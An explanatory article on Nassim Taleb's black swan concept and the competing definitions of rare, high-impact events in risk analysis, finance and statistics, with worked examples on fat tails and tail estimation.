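# Black swan events: Taleb's concept and rival definitions of rare, high-impact events

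## What Taleb meant by a black swan

Nassim Nicholas Taleb uses "black swan" to mean an event that lies outside an observer's expectations, has an extreme impact, and looks predictable afterwards. Taleb is a former options trader who became a professor of risk engineering at New York University. His book *The Black Swan* (2007) sold more than three million copies, and its examples include the outbreak of war in 1914, the stock market crash of 1987 and the spread of the internet. Risk analysts, economists and machine-learning researchers have since adopted the phrase without agreeing on its meaning. Some use it for any rare disaster, some only for events that nobody had imagined, and some for a misjudgement about a world that has not changed.

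### From Juvenal to the philosophers

The image of the black swan is much older than Taleb's theory. In his sixth satire, the Roman poet Juvenal complained that a perfect wife was as rare on earth as a black swan. Europeans knew only white swans, so he meant that nobody would ever meet such a wife, and Londoners in the sixteenth century still used the phrase for an impossibility. In 1697, Dutch sailors under Willem de Vlamingh saw black swans in Western Australia. After that, the phrase came to suggest something people think is impossible until it happens.

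Philosophers have used the black swan to discuss induction, the step from observed cases to a general rule. Millions of white swans support the statement "all swans are white" without proving it, and one black swan refutes it. David Hume argued in the eighteenth century that no run of past cases can logically guarantee the next one. In the nineteenth, John Stuart Mill cited the belief that all swans are white as a generalisation that later experience overturned. In the twentieth, Karl Popper based his philosophy of science on the idea that observation can refute a universal law but never establish it.

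Taleb adds impact to the definition. In the logical problem, all false generalisations count equally, whatever the consequences of believing them. The sighting of 1697 refuted a belief that almost everyone in Europe held, but it changed very few lives, so it was not a Black Swan by Taleb's standard. He made this explicit in the second edition of his book by adding the words "unlike the bird" to his requirement of extreme impact. He also explains in that edition that his own problem is how exceptional events degrade prediction, and how people can withstand the harmful ones while staying exposed to the beneficial ones. He capitalises "Black Swan" when he means the event but not when he means the logical example.

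### Three attributes and a shorter version

Taleb (2007), in *Prologue to The Black Swan*, gives the event three attributes:

1. It is an outlier. It lies outside regular expectations because "nothing in the past can convincingly point to its possibility".
2. It has an extreme impact.
3. After it has happened, people concoct explanations that make it seem explainable and predictable.

He then shortens the list to "rarity, extreme impact, and retrospective (though not prospective) predictability". This replaces the first attribute, lying outside expectations, with rarity, which depends on how often an event happens rather than on what people believe. Engineers expect a once-a-century flood even though it is rare, while the first case of something entirely new has no track record from which to estimate a frequency. Barth and Schreft (2025) argue in *Black Swans and Financial Stability*, a Federal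 Reserve working paper, that people can call an event rare only if they already know that it happens now and then. Many of the later disputes stem from this ambiguity in the first attribute.

The impact can be good or bad. Taleb's examples include scientific discoveries and successful inventions, though most later writers discuss only catastrophes. He also calls it a Black Swan when something everyone is sure will happen does not.

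The third attribute concerns people's behaviour afterwards. Nobody can check it before the event, and since Taleb attributes it to human nature, it should follow almost any striking event, so it does little to distinguish one event from another. It is more useful for explaining why people learn so little from being surprised. Taleb recalls that after the crash of 1987 half of America's traders braced for another one every October, although no earlier crash had given warning of the first. They expected the same surprise again because of the explanation they had fitted to the last one.

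Taleb also makes the much larger claim that a small number of Black Swans "explain almost everything in our world". A reader can accept that the three attributes define a useful category and still doubt this larger claim.

In *Why Did The Crisis of 2008 Happen?*, Taleb (2010) blames the crisis on the misperception and hiding of the risks of "consequential low probability events (Black Swans)". This shorter definition keeps low probability and large consequences but omits the explaining away after the event. Taken alone, it would cover a once-a-century flood. Taleb plainly means something narrower, because he insists in the same essay that nobody can measure the probabilities of such events.

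A different two-part version also circulates as Taleb's 2010 definition: an event so rare and so far outside expectations that it is unpredictable, with extreme effects that may be beneficial or catastrophic. Those words are Barth and Schreft's paraphrase. Taleb still lists all three attributes on the page they cite from the second edition.

### The turkey and the butcher

Taleb's best-known illustration, in his chapter *One Thousand and One Days, or How Not to Be a Sucker*, adapts one by the philosopher Bertrand Russell. People feed a turkey every day for a thousand days, and each meal strengthens the bird's belief that humans look after its interests. They kill it on the afternoon of the Wednesday before Thanksgiving.

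Suppose the turkey predicts its meals using the rule of succession, which the mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace devised. After *n* successes in a row, the rule gives a chance of (*n* + 1)/(*n* + 2) that the next trial will also succeed. The turkey therefore puts the chance of a day without food at 1 in 12 after ten meals, 1 in 102 after a hundred, and 1 in 1,002 after a thousand. Each meal makes it more confident, so it feels safest just before it is killed. Its arithmetic is correct, but the rule wrongly assumes that the chance of a meal is the same every day.

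Because the butcher knows the date, nothing unexpected happens for him on day 1,001, and Taleb concludes that a Black Swan exists only relative to someone's expectations. This is hard to reconcile with his first attribute, that *nothing* in the past points to the event, which is worded as if everyone had the same past. Plenty in the butcher's past pointed to it. Taleb resolves this in favour of the relative view in a footnote in *On the Plumage of Birds*, where he writes that the Black Swan results from people's limited or distorted knowledge, and above all from their confidence in it. He adds that the worst mistake his interpreters make is to look for an "objective Black Swan" that every observer would recognise. He notes that the attacks of 11 September 2001 were a Black Swan for the victims but not for the perpetrators.

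Whether an event was a black swan therefore depends on the observer and on what that observer knew at the time, which can change. Taleb recounts that in the summer of 1982, large American banks lost close to everything they had ever earned when their borrowers in South and Central America defaulted together. A banker who lent to the same countries in 1983 could still lose the money, but could hardly claim that nothing in the past had pointed to the risk.

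Taleb says that science can remove a Black Swan by making the event foreseeable, but can also create one by persuading people that the event cannot happen. His example is Long-Term Capital Management, an investment fund that used the methods of two Nobel laureates in economics and collapsed in 1998. He argues that the fund's bell-curve mathematics made its managers overconfident.

Expectations can change how much harm an event does. Taleb's example is the Indian Ocean tsunami of December 2004. If people had expected it, fewer would have lived on the threatened coasts and a warning system would have been in place, so the same wave would have done much less harm. His first two attributes are therefore not independent, since part of the impact comes from the surprise.

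One objection to treating surprise as relative is that almost any serious event becomes a black swan for somebody sufficiently ignorant, and the label then reflects that person's ignorance rather than the event. A regulator deciding what to prepare for needs to know whose expectations count. Barth and Schreft address this by using the common wisdom of the time as their standard, so one informed dissenter does not change whether an event qualifies. Taleb's relative view is still useful in practice because it directs attention to what the turkey could have done, which was to find out more about butchers or depend on them less.

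### A working vocabulary

The rival definitions draw on a few ideas about probability, and an urn of coloured balls can illustrate most of them. Someone draws a ball, looks at it and puts it back.

A *probability distribution* is a list of the possible outcomes and the chance of each. If an urn holds 30 red balls and 60 yellow ones, the distribution for a single draw is one third red and two thirds yellow. Taleb's *Glossary* (2007) defines it as "the model used to calculate the odds of different events". The word "model" is right because, outside games of chance, the distribution has to be inferred. As Taleb (2008) writes in *The Fourth Quadrant*, people observe events and never distributions, and many different distributions can fit the same events.

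A distribution has a *fat tail* when extreme values are far more likely than they would be under a bell curve, the symmetrical curve that fits quantities such as human height. Taleb illustrates the difference with a group of a thousand people. Adding the heaviest person on the planet hardly changes their combined weight, because someone of 600 kilograms adds less than 1 per cent to a thousand people of 70 kilograms each. If Bill Gates joins instead, he holds almost all of the group's combined wealth. Taleb calls domains like weight Mediocristan and domains like wealth Extremistan.

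Bell curves and fat tails differ in how fast the odds of extreme values fall. Under a bell curve, about 1 value in 44 lies more than two standard deviations (the usual measure of spread) above the average, 1 in 740 more than three, and 1 in 31,600 more than four, so the odds fall by a larger factor at each step. Under a simple fat-tailed rule, doubling the size of a loss might always divide its frequency by four. If 1 loss in 100 exceeds a million dollars, then 1 in 400 exceeds two million and 1 in 1,600 exceeds four million. A fat tail does not by itself make a black swan, because an investor who knows that losses follow such a rule will expect an enormous one eventually, even without knowing when.

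*Risk*, as the economist Frank Knight defined it in 1921, is uncertainty that people can measure. *Knightian uncertainty* is the kind to which they can attach no well-founded probability. Suppose an urn holds 30 red balls and 60 others that are yellow or black in an undisclosed proportion. A bet on red is a risk, because the chance of red is one third. A bet on yellow involves Knightian uncertainty, because the chance of yellow could be anything from zero to two thirds, although the gambler still knows which colors could be drawn.

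An *unknown unknown* is an event that nobody involved had considered possible before it happened. For example, the gambler, who has been arguing about yellow and black, reaches in and is stung by a wasp. No probability was wrong, because a wasp was not on the list of possible outcomes. Donald Rumsfeld made the phrase famous when he was US Secretary of Defense, but it was in use before then.

The last distinction is between stationary and non-stationary environments. *A Black Swan Hypothesis* (Lee, Park and colleagues, 2024), a machine learning paper, defines it for a decision-maker who acts step by step. The environment is *stationary* if two things stay fixed over time: the probability that a given action in a given situation leads to each possible next situation, and the reward that the action brings there. If either changes, the environment is non-stationary. An urn is stationary if nobody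 tampers with it, but not if somebody adds black balls between draws.

A stationary process need not be calm or predictable. If an urn holds 999 white balls and one black one, and many people each make 500 draws, putting the ball back every time, about 61 per cent of them will never see the black ball. Some will decide that there is none and bet more than they can afford on white. They will be astonished when black comes up, although the contents of the urn have not changed.

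### Where the later definitions part company

Barth and Schreft point out that writers have called the Covid-19 pandemic a black swan, a grey swan (known to be possible, with a poorly known probability) and a white swan (well understood and sure to come sooner or later). These writers disagree less about the facts of the virus than about what qualifies an event for each label. Choosing a label involves four questions, and the answers can differ for the same event.

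We can tell whether an event was rare only by counting comparable events, and someone has to decide which events are comparable. An event can also be more or less conceivable. The observer may never have thought of it, may have thought of it and ruled it out, or may have taken it seriously without being able to give it a probability.

Taleb uses the example of Captain E. J. Smith, who, by a well-known account, remarked in 1907 that in all his years at sea he had never been in an accident worth speaking of. Five years later he went down with the *Titanic*. Disasters on that scale were rare, but shipwreck was conceivable, which is why the ship carried lifeboats. Anyone who reserves the term "black swan" for unknown unknowns must therefore exclude the sinking, whereas Taleb uses the captain's clean record to show how a surprise builds up.

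To be a black swan in Taleb's sense, an event must also be severe. The first black swan that Europeans saw surprised them but was not severe. Severity, like surprise, depends on the observer. In Taleb's turkey example, the slaughter is a disaster for the turkey but routine work for the butcher.

The hardest question to settle is whether the surprise came from the world or from the observer. To the turkey, the world changed on day 1,001, but the butcher sees the same routine he has followed for years, fattening the birds and then killing them before the holiday. Both descriptions are correct. The environment is stationary if the description of it includes the date, but otherwise the rules seem to change overnight. Only one description fits the urn with one black ball, because the ball was there all along.

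Taleb traces black swans both to the world and to the observer. He thinks the world has grown more complicated since the industrial revolution, with more feedback. He also holds that the Black Swan is a product of limited or distorted knowledge. His *Glossary* describes randomness as incomplete information, so what he cannot guess is random to him, whether or not the process is truly unpredictable. Lee and colleagues write that the standard view traces black swans to an unpredictable and changing environment, and they cite several algorithms built on that assumption. That view covers only the first of Taleb's two sources. Lee and colleagues make a more exact claim about the observer than Taleb does, that a decision-maker who misjudges both the likelihood and the reward of an outcome can meet a black swan even if the environment does not change.

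## Rival definitions in risk research

Risk analysts have to advise the people who run oil platforms, power stations and banks before anything goes wrong. A definition that depends on how people explain an event afterwards is of little use to them, so most of the definitions they have proposed since 2007 leave out Taleb's third attribute and depend on what somebody knew beforehand. These definitions differ on whose knowledge counts and how complete the ignorance must be.

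### Aven's three kinds of surprise

Terje Aven, a professor at the University of Stavanger in Norway, has proposed the broadest of these definitions. Aven (2015), in *Implications of black swans to the foundations and practice of risk assessment*, treats a black swan as a surprising extreme event relative to somebody's knowledge or beliefs. Nothing in this requires the event to be rare, or requires anyone to explain it away later. He divides such events into three types:

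- *Unknown unknowns* are events of a kind that nobody knew about, scientists included. A new type of virus is the usual example.
- *Unknown knowns* are events that the people assessing the risk did not know about, although others did.
- *Dismissed events*, to give his longer description a short name, are events that the assessors knew about but thought so improbable that they did not believe they would happen.

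The Norwegian Oil and Gas Association's *Black Swans* (2017), an industry guide to which Aven was a key contributor, illustrates the types with a container of drinking water. John drinks from it every day, and one day it holds poison. If he had never considered the possibility, the poisoning is an unknown known, because others know that such things happen. It is also an unknown known if professional analysts listed the poisons that might get in but missed one familiar to other specialists. It is a dismissed event if the analysts considered the poison but ruled it out on physical grounds, and conditions in the container differed from their assumptions. It is an unknown unknown only if the poison was new to science.

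An unknown unknown can become an unknown known when knowledge of it accumulates but doesn't reach everyone who needs it. Ale, Hartford and Slater (2020) give an example from bridge building in *Dragons, black swans and decisions*. They write that until the Tacoma Narrows Bridge collapsed in 1940, it had never occurred to engineers that wind could make a bridge flutter and fall. In 1996 the Erasmus Bridge in Rotterdam had to close shortly after it opened so that engineers could deal with the same effect.

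Aven separates the types because they call for different measures. People can often discover an unknown known by asking others. Ale and colleagues point out that Willem de Vlamingh could have learned about black swans from any Australian, and that the Australians were surprised instead by the arrival of tall white people. They put the 1986 loss of the space shuttle *Challenger* in the same category, because technicians' knowledge of how the booster seals behaved in the cold did not reach managers. Asking does not help with an unknown unknown, so the remaining defence is resilience, which the Norwegian association describes as the ability to cope with stresses that nobody has identified. It concedes that resilience is hard to measure, just as nobody can test how a body will handle an unknown illness.

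Dismissed events are the hardest to guard against by asking what could happen, because the assessors have already considered them and judged them too unlikely to matter. That probability may be low enough for one party to ignore but not for another. If an accident has a 1 in 10,000 chance of happening on one oil installation next year, the manager of that installation might reasonably put it aside. A regulator responsible for 100 such installations faces a chance of about 1 in 100, and should not be very surprised if the accident happens.

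The probability may also rest on very little evidence. The association compares a normal coin with one that nobody is allowed to inspect. Most people would give heads a 50 per cent chance in both cases, but they have evidence only for the normal coin, from its symmetry and long experience. In the same way, "1 in 10,000" can summarise decades of records or a guess. Even experiments can mislead. Until about 1960, engineers accepted that natural gas could not explode in the open air, and test results supported them. Those tests had used too little gas, and later trials with larger quantities showed that all hydrocarbon gases can explode in the open.

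The gas example also shows a weakness in the classification. The explosion counts as a dismissed event because everybody had considered it and ruled it out, but it also resembles an unknown unknown because the engineers could not have asked anyone better informed. Researchers who apply Aven's scheme do not always classify events as he would. Jore (2016) describes a major tornado in Norway as an unknown unknown, while noting that such tornadoes strike North America every year. By Aven's criteria, it is at most an unknown known, and it is a dismissed event for any Norwegian planner who has heard of tornadoes but left them out of the plan.

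### Should only unknown unknowns count?

Haugen and Vinnem (2015), in *Perspectives on risk and the unforeseen*, want to reserve the term "black swan" for unknown unknowns. They use cases to argue that the wider definition misleads people and leads to poor risk management, and they call it counterproductive for preventing serious accidents or limiting their damage.

Ale and colleagues, who also regard only unknown unknowns as real black swans, describe how a broader definition can do harm. Suppose somebody at a chemical plant welds a safety valve shut. The designers fitted the valve for a reason, but the chief executive has never heard of it. When the plant explodes, the executive can truthfully say that, given what he knew, the accident surprised him, and on Aven's definition it counts as a black swan. Ale and colleagues call this a "get out of jail free" card. The blame passes to the operator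 who made the last mistake, and managers who think catastrophes are unforeseeable see no need for contingency plans.

Aven kept the wider definition, and the 2017 guide still uses all three types. The guide also includes two points that bear on the objection. First, unknown unknowns are unlikely in an industry with as much knowledge and experience as petroleum. If the term covered only those, it would exclude the surprises the industry actually encounters and apply only to accidents it will hardly ever suffer. Second, the Norwegian Oil and Gas Association does not regard surprise as an excuse. It writes that unforeseen incidents largely reflect a failure to see what was coming "even when we ought to", and it wants staff to use the idea before an accident to look for what they have missed.

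The two sides would mostly sort the same accidents into the same three types. They disagree about how using a single name for all three affects people's behaviour. Cases can show that managers sometimes abuse the label, but not whether companies that use it broadly prepare better or worse than companies that do not. The wider definition is safest when the speaker also names the type, because "it was a black swan" does not tell listeners whether anybody could have prevented the accident.

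### Black swans and perfect storms

In *On "Black Swans" and "Perfect Storms"* (2012), Elisabeth Paté-Cornell, a professor of management science and engineering at Stanford University, associates the black swan with *epistemic* uncertainty, which comes from missing knowledge, and the perfect storm with *aleatory* uncertainty, which comes from chance. A gambler drawing balls from an urn faces epistemic uncertainty if they don't know how many are yellow, and aleatory uncertainty about which ball will come out next even if they know the exact contents.

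The second image, the perfect storm, comes from an Atlantic storm, later the subject of a film, that combined a storm from the United States, a cold front from the north and the remains of a tropical storm. Each was a familiar kind of weather, but the combination was rare. According to Stanford's account of the research, *How 'black swans' and 'perfect storms' become lame excuses for bad risk* (2012), Paté-Cornell argues that analysts can assess such combinations in advance because people have already observed the components and how they depend on one another.

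Dependences between events can matter more than the events' individual probabilities. If three kinds of bad weather each occur in one month in ten and are independent, all three coincide in one month in 1,000, or about once in 83 years. If instead the first brings the second half the time, and the two together bring the third half the time, all three coincide in one month in 40, or about once in three years and four months. An analyst who estimates each kind's probability correctly but assumes independence will underestimate the risk of all three coinciding by a factor of 25.

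Paté-Cornell reserves the term "black swan" for events that people could not have imagined because they had known nothing like them. She considers such events extremely rare and gives the AIDS virus as one of very few examples. More often there are early signs, as with a new strain of flu, and people who watch for them can respond quickly. She says the designers of the Fukushima Daiichi nuclear plant ignored earthquakes in 869 and 1611 that had produced waves similar to those of March 2011. She calls the resulting accident a failure to assess basic probabilities from experience and elementary logic, although some observers called it a perfect storm.

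Her main complaint is that people in industry and government use both images as excuses to wait for an accident before acting on the risk. In The Conversation's *Coronavirus is significant but is it a true black swan event*, the managing director of a Canadian institute for disaster research makes the same complaint about Covid-19. He argues that if people treat the outbreak as astronomically rare, those responsible for preparing will dismiss their failures and nobody will get ready for the next one.

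Paté-Cornell recommends breaking a system into parts, estimating how each part can fail, and tracing how the failures combine. She includes the staff, whose errors she often traces to how managers train and reward them. After using this method to study anaesthesia accidents, she proposed that anaesthetists retrain and recertify. She rejects the complaint that such an analysis needs hard statistics, because analysts use it when they have no reliable statistics for the system as a whole. The analysis can only cover parts and links that somebody has thought of. A blood bank could not have included HIV in its calculations in 1970, when the virus was unknown, whereas analysts could have included a tsunami in the calculations for Fukushima.

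The 2010 blowout on the Deepwater Horizon, a drilling rig in the Gulf of Mexico, illustrates the dispute over the wider definition. The Norwegian association treats the accident as a black swan. It says analysts expect blowouts, but not this combination of failures: the crew misjudged the results of pressure tests and missed log data showing that fluid was entering the well, the diverter could not divert the gas, and a cutting valve failed to seal the well. PR Newswire's *Government, Industry Can Better Manage Risks Of Very Rare Catastrophic Events*, the announcement of Paté-Cornell's paper, presents the accident as a case of industry and regulators waiting for a disaster before taking safety measures.

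The association distinguishes a perfect storm from a dismissed event by the quality of the figures. Oceanographers can say fairly precisely how often waves reach a given height, and engineers build platforms to match, accepting that a higher wave may come. No comparable record exists for a crew misreading a particular test on the day a valve fails, so analysts must rely on judgement. Paté-Cornell has more confidence in such judgements than the association does, especially where people are involved. An accident of this kind therefore counts as a calculable conjunction or a surprise depending on how well analysts can estimate human error.

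### Crossing impact with prior awareness

Barth and Schreft, two economists concerned with financial crises, classify events by how large their consequences were and what people knew beforehand. Events with low or moderate consequences are *ducks*, whatever people knew. Events with high or extreme consequences are *swans*, and their colour depends on what people knew beforehand.

A white swan is infrequent but well understood, and existing models describe it within acceptable tolerances. A grey swan is within human experience but poorly understood. People can keep their models after it happens, but they have to change the numbers in them considerably. A black swan is an event that nobody had thought possible, or that common opinion had misunderstood so badly that the prevailing models were missing or wrong in critical ways, so people have to build new models afterwards.

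Barth and Schreft drop rarity from the definition because people can place an event in the tail of a probability distribution only if they have a roughly correct model of what causes what. They define a black swan as an event for which the accepted model is badly wrong, so nobody can call it likely or unlikely. People can judge how rare it was only afterwards, and with a better model they may decide it was almost inevitable. On this view, a once-a-century storm with severe effects is a white swan, because forecasters know the odds.

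The argument shows that rarity can't be used as a test before the event, but not that an event can't be both rare and unforeseen. In the urn with one black ball among 999 white ones, black is rare whether or not the players suspect it is there. Taleb's two wordings are compatible if "rare" describes the urn and "outside expectations" describes what the players believe. His readers go wrong when they take an estimate of rarity from the players, whose model is wrong.

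A type of event can change colour. Once a black swan has happened, people know that such events are possible, so the next one is grey. Grey swans turn white as people study more of them. The process can also reverse. Supervisors had come to understand bank runs well, and deposit insurance had made them less likely, but the failure of Silicon Valley Bank in 2023 showed that online banking and the growth of uninsured deposits had changed the risk.

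Each colour needs a different policy. Markets can handle much of the risk from white swans, because people who know the odds can spread a risk or pay someone else to take it, as a wheat farmer does by selling next year's crop at a fixed price. Markets will price grey swans inaccurately, and they cannot price black swans at all, because nobody knows the risk exists. Barth and Schreft therefore recommend resilience, which they define as the ability to withstand a shock without damage that compromises viability. Resilience also depends on recovery time, so a forest that needs a century to grow back after a severe fire was not resilient.

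They ask for policies that adapt to changing conditions, apply to nearly all markets and firms, and cover the system as a whole. Their examples are automatic stabilisers, financial buffers and emergency backstops. None of these requires officials to foresee the next crisis better than bankers do.

The scheme omits Aven's unknown knowns, which are events known to one group but not to another. Barth and Schreft mention the phrase in a footnote, but they take it to mean events that people understand instinctively without being aware of them, and they exclude those as irrelevant to financial stability. Unknown knowns in Aven's sense are highly relevant to a bank whose traders understand a danger that its directors have never heard of.

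### Whose common wisdom?

Barth and Schreft say that their standard of common wisdom keeps the black swan from being in the eye of the beholder. But the standard still depends on whose wisdom counts, even for the original black swan. The common wisdom that all swans are white was European, and Ale and colleagues observe that the Australians knew better.

The same choice arises within one country. Before 1960, engineers shared a firm opinion on whether natural gas could explode in the open air, while most other people presumably had none. In finance, the common wisdom might be that of supervisors, traders, academic economists or the public, whose views differ. Barth and Schreft's standard cannot be applied to a disaster that specialists expect but the public has never heard of until somebody specifies whose awareness it measures.

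Classifying an event as grey or black requires a second judgement. The people who sold insurance on mortgage bonds in 2007 assumed that house prices could not fall in many American states at once. Models of mortgage losses represent the tendency of prices to fall together as a number. An economist can say that this number was too low and needed a large correction, which makes the housing crash a grey swan, or that a model with such an assumption was fundamentally wrong, which makes it black. Barth and Schreft call the 2008 crisis black, but the definition alone does not require that choice.

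Barth and Schreft also supply a checklist for classifying events afterwards. It covers official intervention, news coverage, coordination between jurisdictions, adaptation by private firms and the interest of legislators. All five record how people reacted, so a well-understood disaster could score highly on every one if it did enough damage. The checklist is therefore weak evidence about what anyone knew before the event. Barth and Schreft say that it often yields only the best available fit.

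They have therefore replaced the individual observer with a community, which is still an observer. This is an improvement because other people can check a classification that names the community and the date. Nobody can reconstruct what every banker privately expected in 2006, but a historian can read that year's textbooks, supervisory reports and market prices.

### Hindsight and degrees of surprise

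In *The black swan paradox* (2025), the psychologist Nicolas Vermeulen doubts that anyone can apply Taleb's definition consistently. He starts from Taleb's statement that the Covid-19 pandemic was "wholly predictable" and so not a black swan. But Taleb's third attribute of a black swan is that people find it predictable after it has happened. If someone said in 2020 that the pandemic was predictable, that could be a reason to reject the label or an example of the hindsight that helps the pandemic qualify for it. Vermeulen calls this a "heads I win, tails you lose" problem and compares it with the liar paradox.

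The comparison with the liar paradox goes too far. "This sentence is false" has no consistent truth value, whereas the pandemic either was or was not outside a given person's expectations in, say, November 2019. A statement made afterwards cannot show whether it was. Vermeulen himself proposes separating anticipation before an event from explanation after it as a remedy. He then applies this distinction to Taleb, who supported his own case with a paper from late January 2020, almost two months after the first reported case. Vermeulen likens this to spotting a tsunami through binoculars a few minutes after the earthquake, which may give a useful warning but does not predict the disaster.

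Vermeulen also compares Covid-19 with the attacks of 11 September 2001, which Taleb does count as a black swan. Terrorists had bombed the World Trade Center in 1993. In 1994 hijackers seized an Air France aircraft, meaning to crash it into the Eiffel Tower, and a Tom Clancy novel described a pilot flying a Boeing 747 into the US Capitol. French intelligence heard in 2000 that Osama bin Laden was planning to hijack American aircraft. Before Covid-19, the World Health Organization had issued thousands of outbreak alerts in 25 years, but none of those outbreaks had done such rapid damage worldwide. Vermeulen concludes that the attacks are hard to call unimaginable, and that the pandemic was not obviously more predictable.

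Hindsight also affects this comparison, because anyone who knows what happened can pick the relevant warnings out of many irrelevant ones. Vermeulen concedes that the attacks were difficult to predict in terms of probability. But his list shows that they were conceivable, which is enough to exclude them under Haugen and Vinnem's definition if a novelist's imagination counts as knowledge.

Whether the COVID-19 pandemic was a black swan also depends on what one takes the event to be. Health officials regularly dealt with outbreaks of new respiratory viruses, but not with pandemics that shut down much of the world economy. Two people can therefore agree about everything that happened in 2020 and still disagree about whether it was a black swan, because one is classifying the virus and the other its consequences.

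Vermeulen proposes replacing the categories with a continuum. He places events along two dimensions, perceived predictability and perceived impact, and expects their positions to vary between people and over time. This suits most real cases, in which some people had some warning. But he offers no scale for either dimension and no data. The scheme also handles unknown unknowns poorly, because nobody can perceive an event as having any degree of predictability before anyone has thought of it. Surprise may come in degrees among events people have considered, but even the ones they rank lowest differ from events they haven't thought of.

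### Grey swans, grey rhinos and wild cards

"Grey swan" has at least two meanings. Taleb, quoted in GARP's *Swans Rhinos and Elephants Are Animating Risk Debates*, uses it for extreme events that people can model, and he credits the mathematician Benoit Mandelbrot. Barth and Schreft use it for events whose odds are poorly known.

*Grey rhino* is the policy analyst Michele Wucker's term for a probable, high-impact threat that people can see coming but neglect. Better forecasts would not help much, because the problem is a failure to act. *Wild card* is an older term from futures research for an improbable, high-impact event that planners add to a scenario to test whether their plans would survive it.

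The terms black swan, grey swan and dragon-king (an extreme event with a different cause from the smaller events around it) overlap. Glette-Iversen and Aven (2021), in *On the meaning of and relationship between dragon-kings, black swans and related concepts*, judged that the relationship between them was still unclear despite considerable research.

### What turns on the choice

| Definition | Rarity | Conceivability | Severity | Observer | Response it points to |
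|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Taleb's black swan | Rare, or outside expectations | Nothing in the observer's past pointed to it | Extreme, good or bad | Each person | Build resilience to the harmful ones and stay exposed to the good ones |
| Aven: unknown unknown | Not required | Nobody knew of it | Extreme | The whole scientific community | Build resilience |
| Aven: unknown known | Not required | Others knew of it | Extreme | The people assessing the risk | Learn from others |
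| Aven: dismissed event | Judged negligibly probable | Known and ruled out | Extreme | The people assessing the risk | Predict better by checking assumptions |
| Haugen and Vinnem's black swan | Not the test | Nobody knew of it | Serious accidents | Everyone | Manage foreseeable accidents as ordinary risks |
| Paté-Cornell's black swan | Extremely rare | Impossible to imagine from past experience | Disastrous | People in general | Watch for early signs and respond fast |
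| Paté-Cornell's perfect storm | A rare conjunction | All components already observed | Worse than the sum of its parts | Does not depend on one | Predict, by calculating the odds of each scenario |
| Barth and Schreft's black swan | Rejected as a test | Outside common wisdom | High or extreme, and widespread | A community | Build resilience |
| Vermeulen's continuum | A matter of degree | A matter of degree | A matter of degree | Each person or group | Fit preparation and public messages to perceived uncertainty |

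Suppose a wave floods a coastal factory whose analysts had considered such waves but dismissed them as too unlikely. Aven would call the flood a black swan and ask why the analysts trusted their estimate. Haugen and Vinnem would not call it a black swan, and neither would Paté-Cornell if local records mentioned earlier waves of that size. They would treat it as a foreseeable accident that the company should have managed. Barth and Schreft would probably call a flood at one factory a "duck" and say the company should have bought insurance.

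The choice of definition also affects spending. If most disasters are unknown knowns or dismissed events, a safety budget should go first to people who search for forgotten evidence and challenge the analysts' assumptions. If most are unknown unknowns, that search will find little, and the money is better spent on spare capacity, reserves and rapid repair. Aven's broad definition at least prompts an organisation to ask which of these it faces. The narrow definitions prevent misuse of the term, but an organisation that adopts one still needs a name and a budget for accidents it knew were possible but dismissed.

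Researchers who want to measure black swans also have to choose between definitions. Assessors who dismiss an event often record a probability for it, and researchers can compare many such probabilities with what later happened. Unknown unknowns have no recorded probabilities, so researchers can only guess their frequency from past surprises, and which events count as surprises depends on whose expectations the compiler consulted.

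## What the statistics of extreme events show

Statisticians can study extreme events by choosing a quantity, such as deaths or money lost, and measuring how often its largest values occur, without considering whether anyone expected them. Taleb's doubts about forecasting rest partly on such measurements and on fat tails, in which the probability of exceeding a value falls slowly as the value increases.

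### How much difference a fat tail makes

The Student t distribution is a symmetrical curve that resembles a bell curve in the middle but has fatter tails. Its degrees of freedom control how fat they are, and lower numbers mean fatter tails. With three degrees of freedom, one standard deviation is √3 units, so a value five standard deviations above the average is 8.66 units above it. The chance of exceeding *k* standard deviations on the high side is

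½ − (1/π) × [*k*/(1 + *k*²) + arctan *k*].

For *k* = 5 this gives 0.00162, or about 1 in 620. A bell curve with the same variance gives about 1 in 3.5 million.

| Standard deviations above the average | Bell curve | Student t, three degrees of freedom |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 in 6 | 1 in 11 |
| 2 | 1 in 44 | 1 in 49 |
| 3 | 1 in 740 | 1 in 144 |
| 4 | 1 in 31,600 | 1 in 324 |
| 5 | 1 in 3.5 million | 1 in 620 |

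A trader who works 250 days a year would wait about 14,000 years for a five-standard-deviation loss under the bell curve, and about two and a half years under the t distribution. Moderate losses, however, are slightly less common under the t distribution. In 200 days of trading, the expected number of losses beyond two standard deviations is between four and five under the bell curve and four under the t distribution, a difference too small to tell the curves apart.

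### Why samples say little about the tail

Taleb argues that the rarer an event is, the more data people need to estimate its frequency, and the less they have. By his rough rule, checking that an event happens once in 1,000 days takes about 3,000 days of records, and checking that one happens once in 5,000 days takes about 15,000, or 60 years of trading. Shorter records often contain no case, just as most runs of 500 draws miss the one black ball in an urn of 1,000. The data can also leave out failures, as when an analyst studies only the banks that still exist.

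*Errors, Robustness, and The Fourth Quadrant* (Taleb, 2008) uses daily prices for 43 economic variables, including shares, currencies, metals and crops. Taleb computed the kurtosis of each, a standard measure of tail weight that raises every deviation to the fourth power. With 10,000 observations from a bell curve, the largest should contribute about 0.6 per cent of the total. For the S&P 500 share index, a single day in 56 years contributed 79 per cent, and for silver, one day in 46 years contributed 94 per cent. Data ending the day before would have given a very different kurtosis.

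Taleb also measured the average size of price moves beyond a given threshold. Under a bell curve, values beyond six standard deviations average only 6.16, so most of them are close to six. Measured in average absolute deviations, upward moves larger than 10 in Taleb's data averaged 13.9, and those larger than 20 averaged 35.9, although there were only six of the latter. Someone who correctly predicts a crash may therefore still badly misjudge its size. Taleb's example is the bank Morgan Stanley, which foresaw a credit crisis but not its extent, and needed rescuing.

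Statisticians often describe such tails with a *power law*. Above some size, the chance that a value exceeds *x* is (*L*/*x*)^α, where *L* sets the scale and α is the *tail exponent*. A lower α means a fatter tail. When α is 2, doubling *x* divides the chance of exceeding it by four. When α is 2 or less, the variance is infinite, and when α is 1 or less, the average is infinite too. The average of a sample is still finite in that case, but it doesn't converge to a fixed value as the sample grows.

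Researchers can estimate the exponent α only roughly, and the predictions are sensitive to it. Taleb calculates that lowering α from 2.3 to 2 in a model of book sales triples the predicted sales from books that sell more than a million copies. In his price data, estimates of α from different samples were off by more than 1 on average, and even a smaller error could multiply the expected loss beyond a threshold by more than ten.

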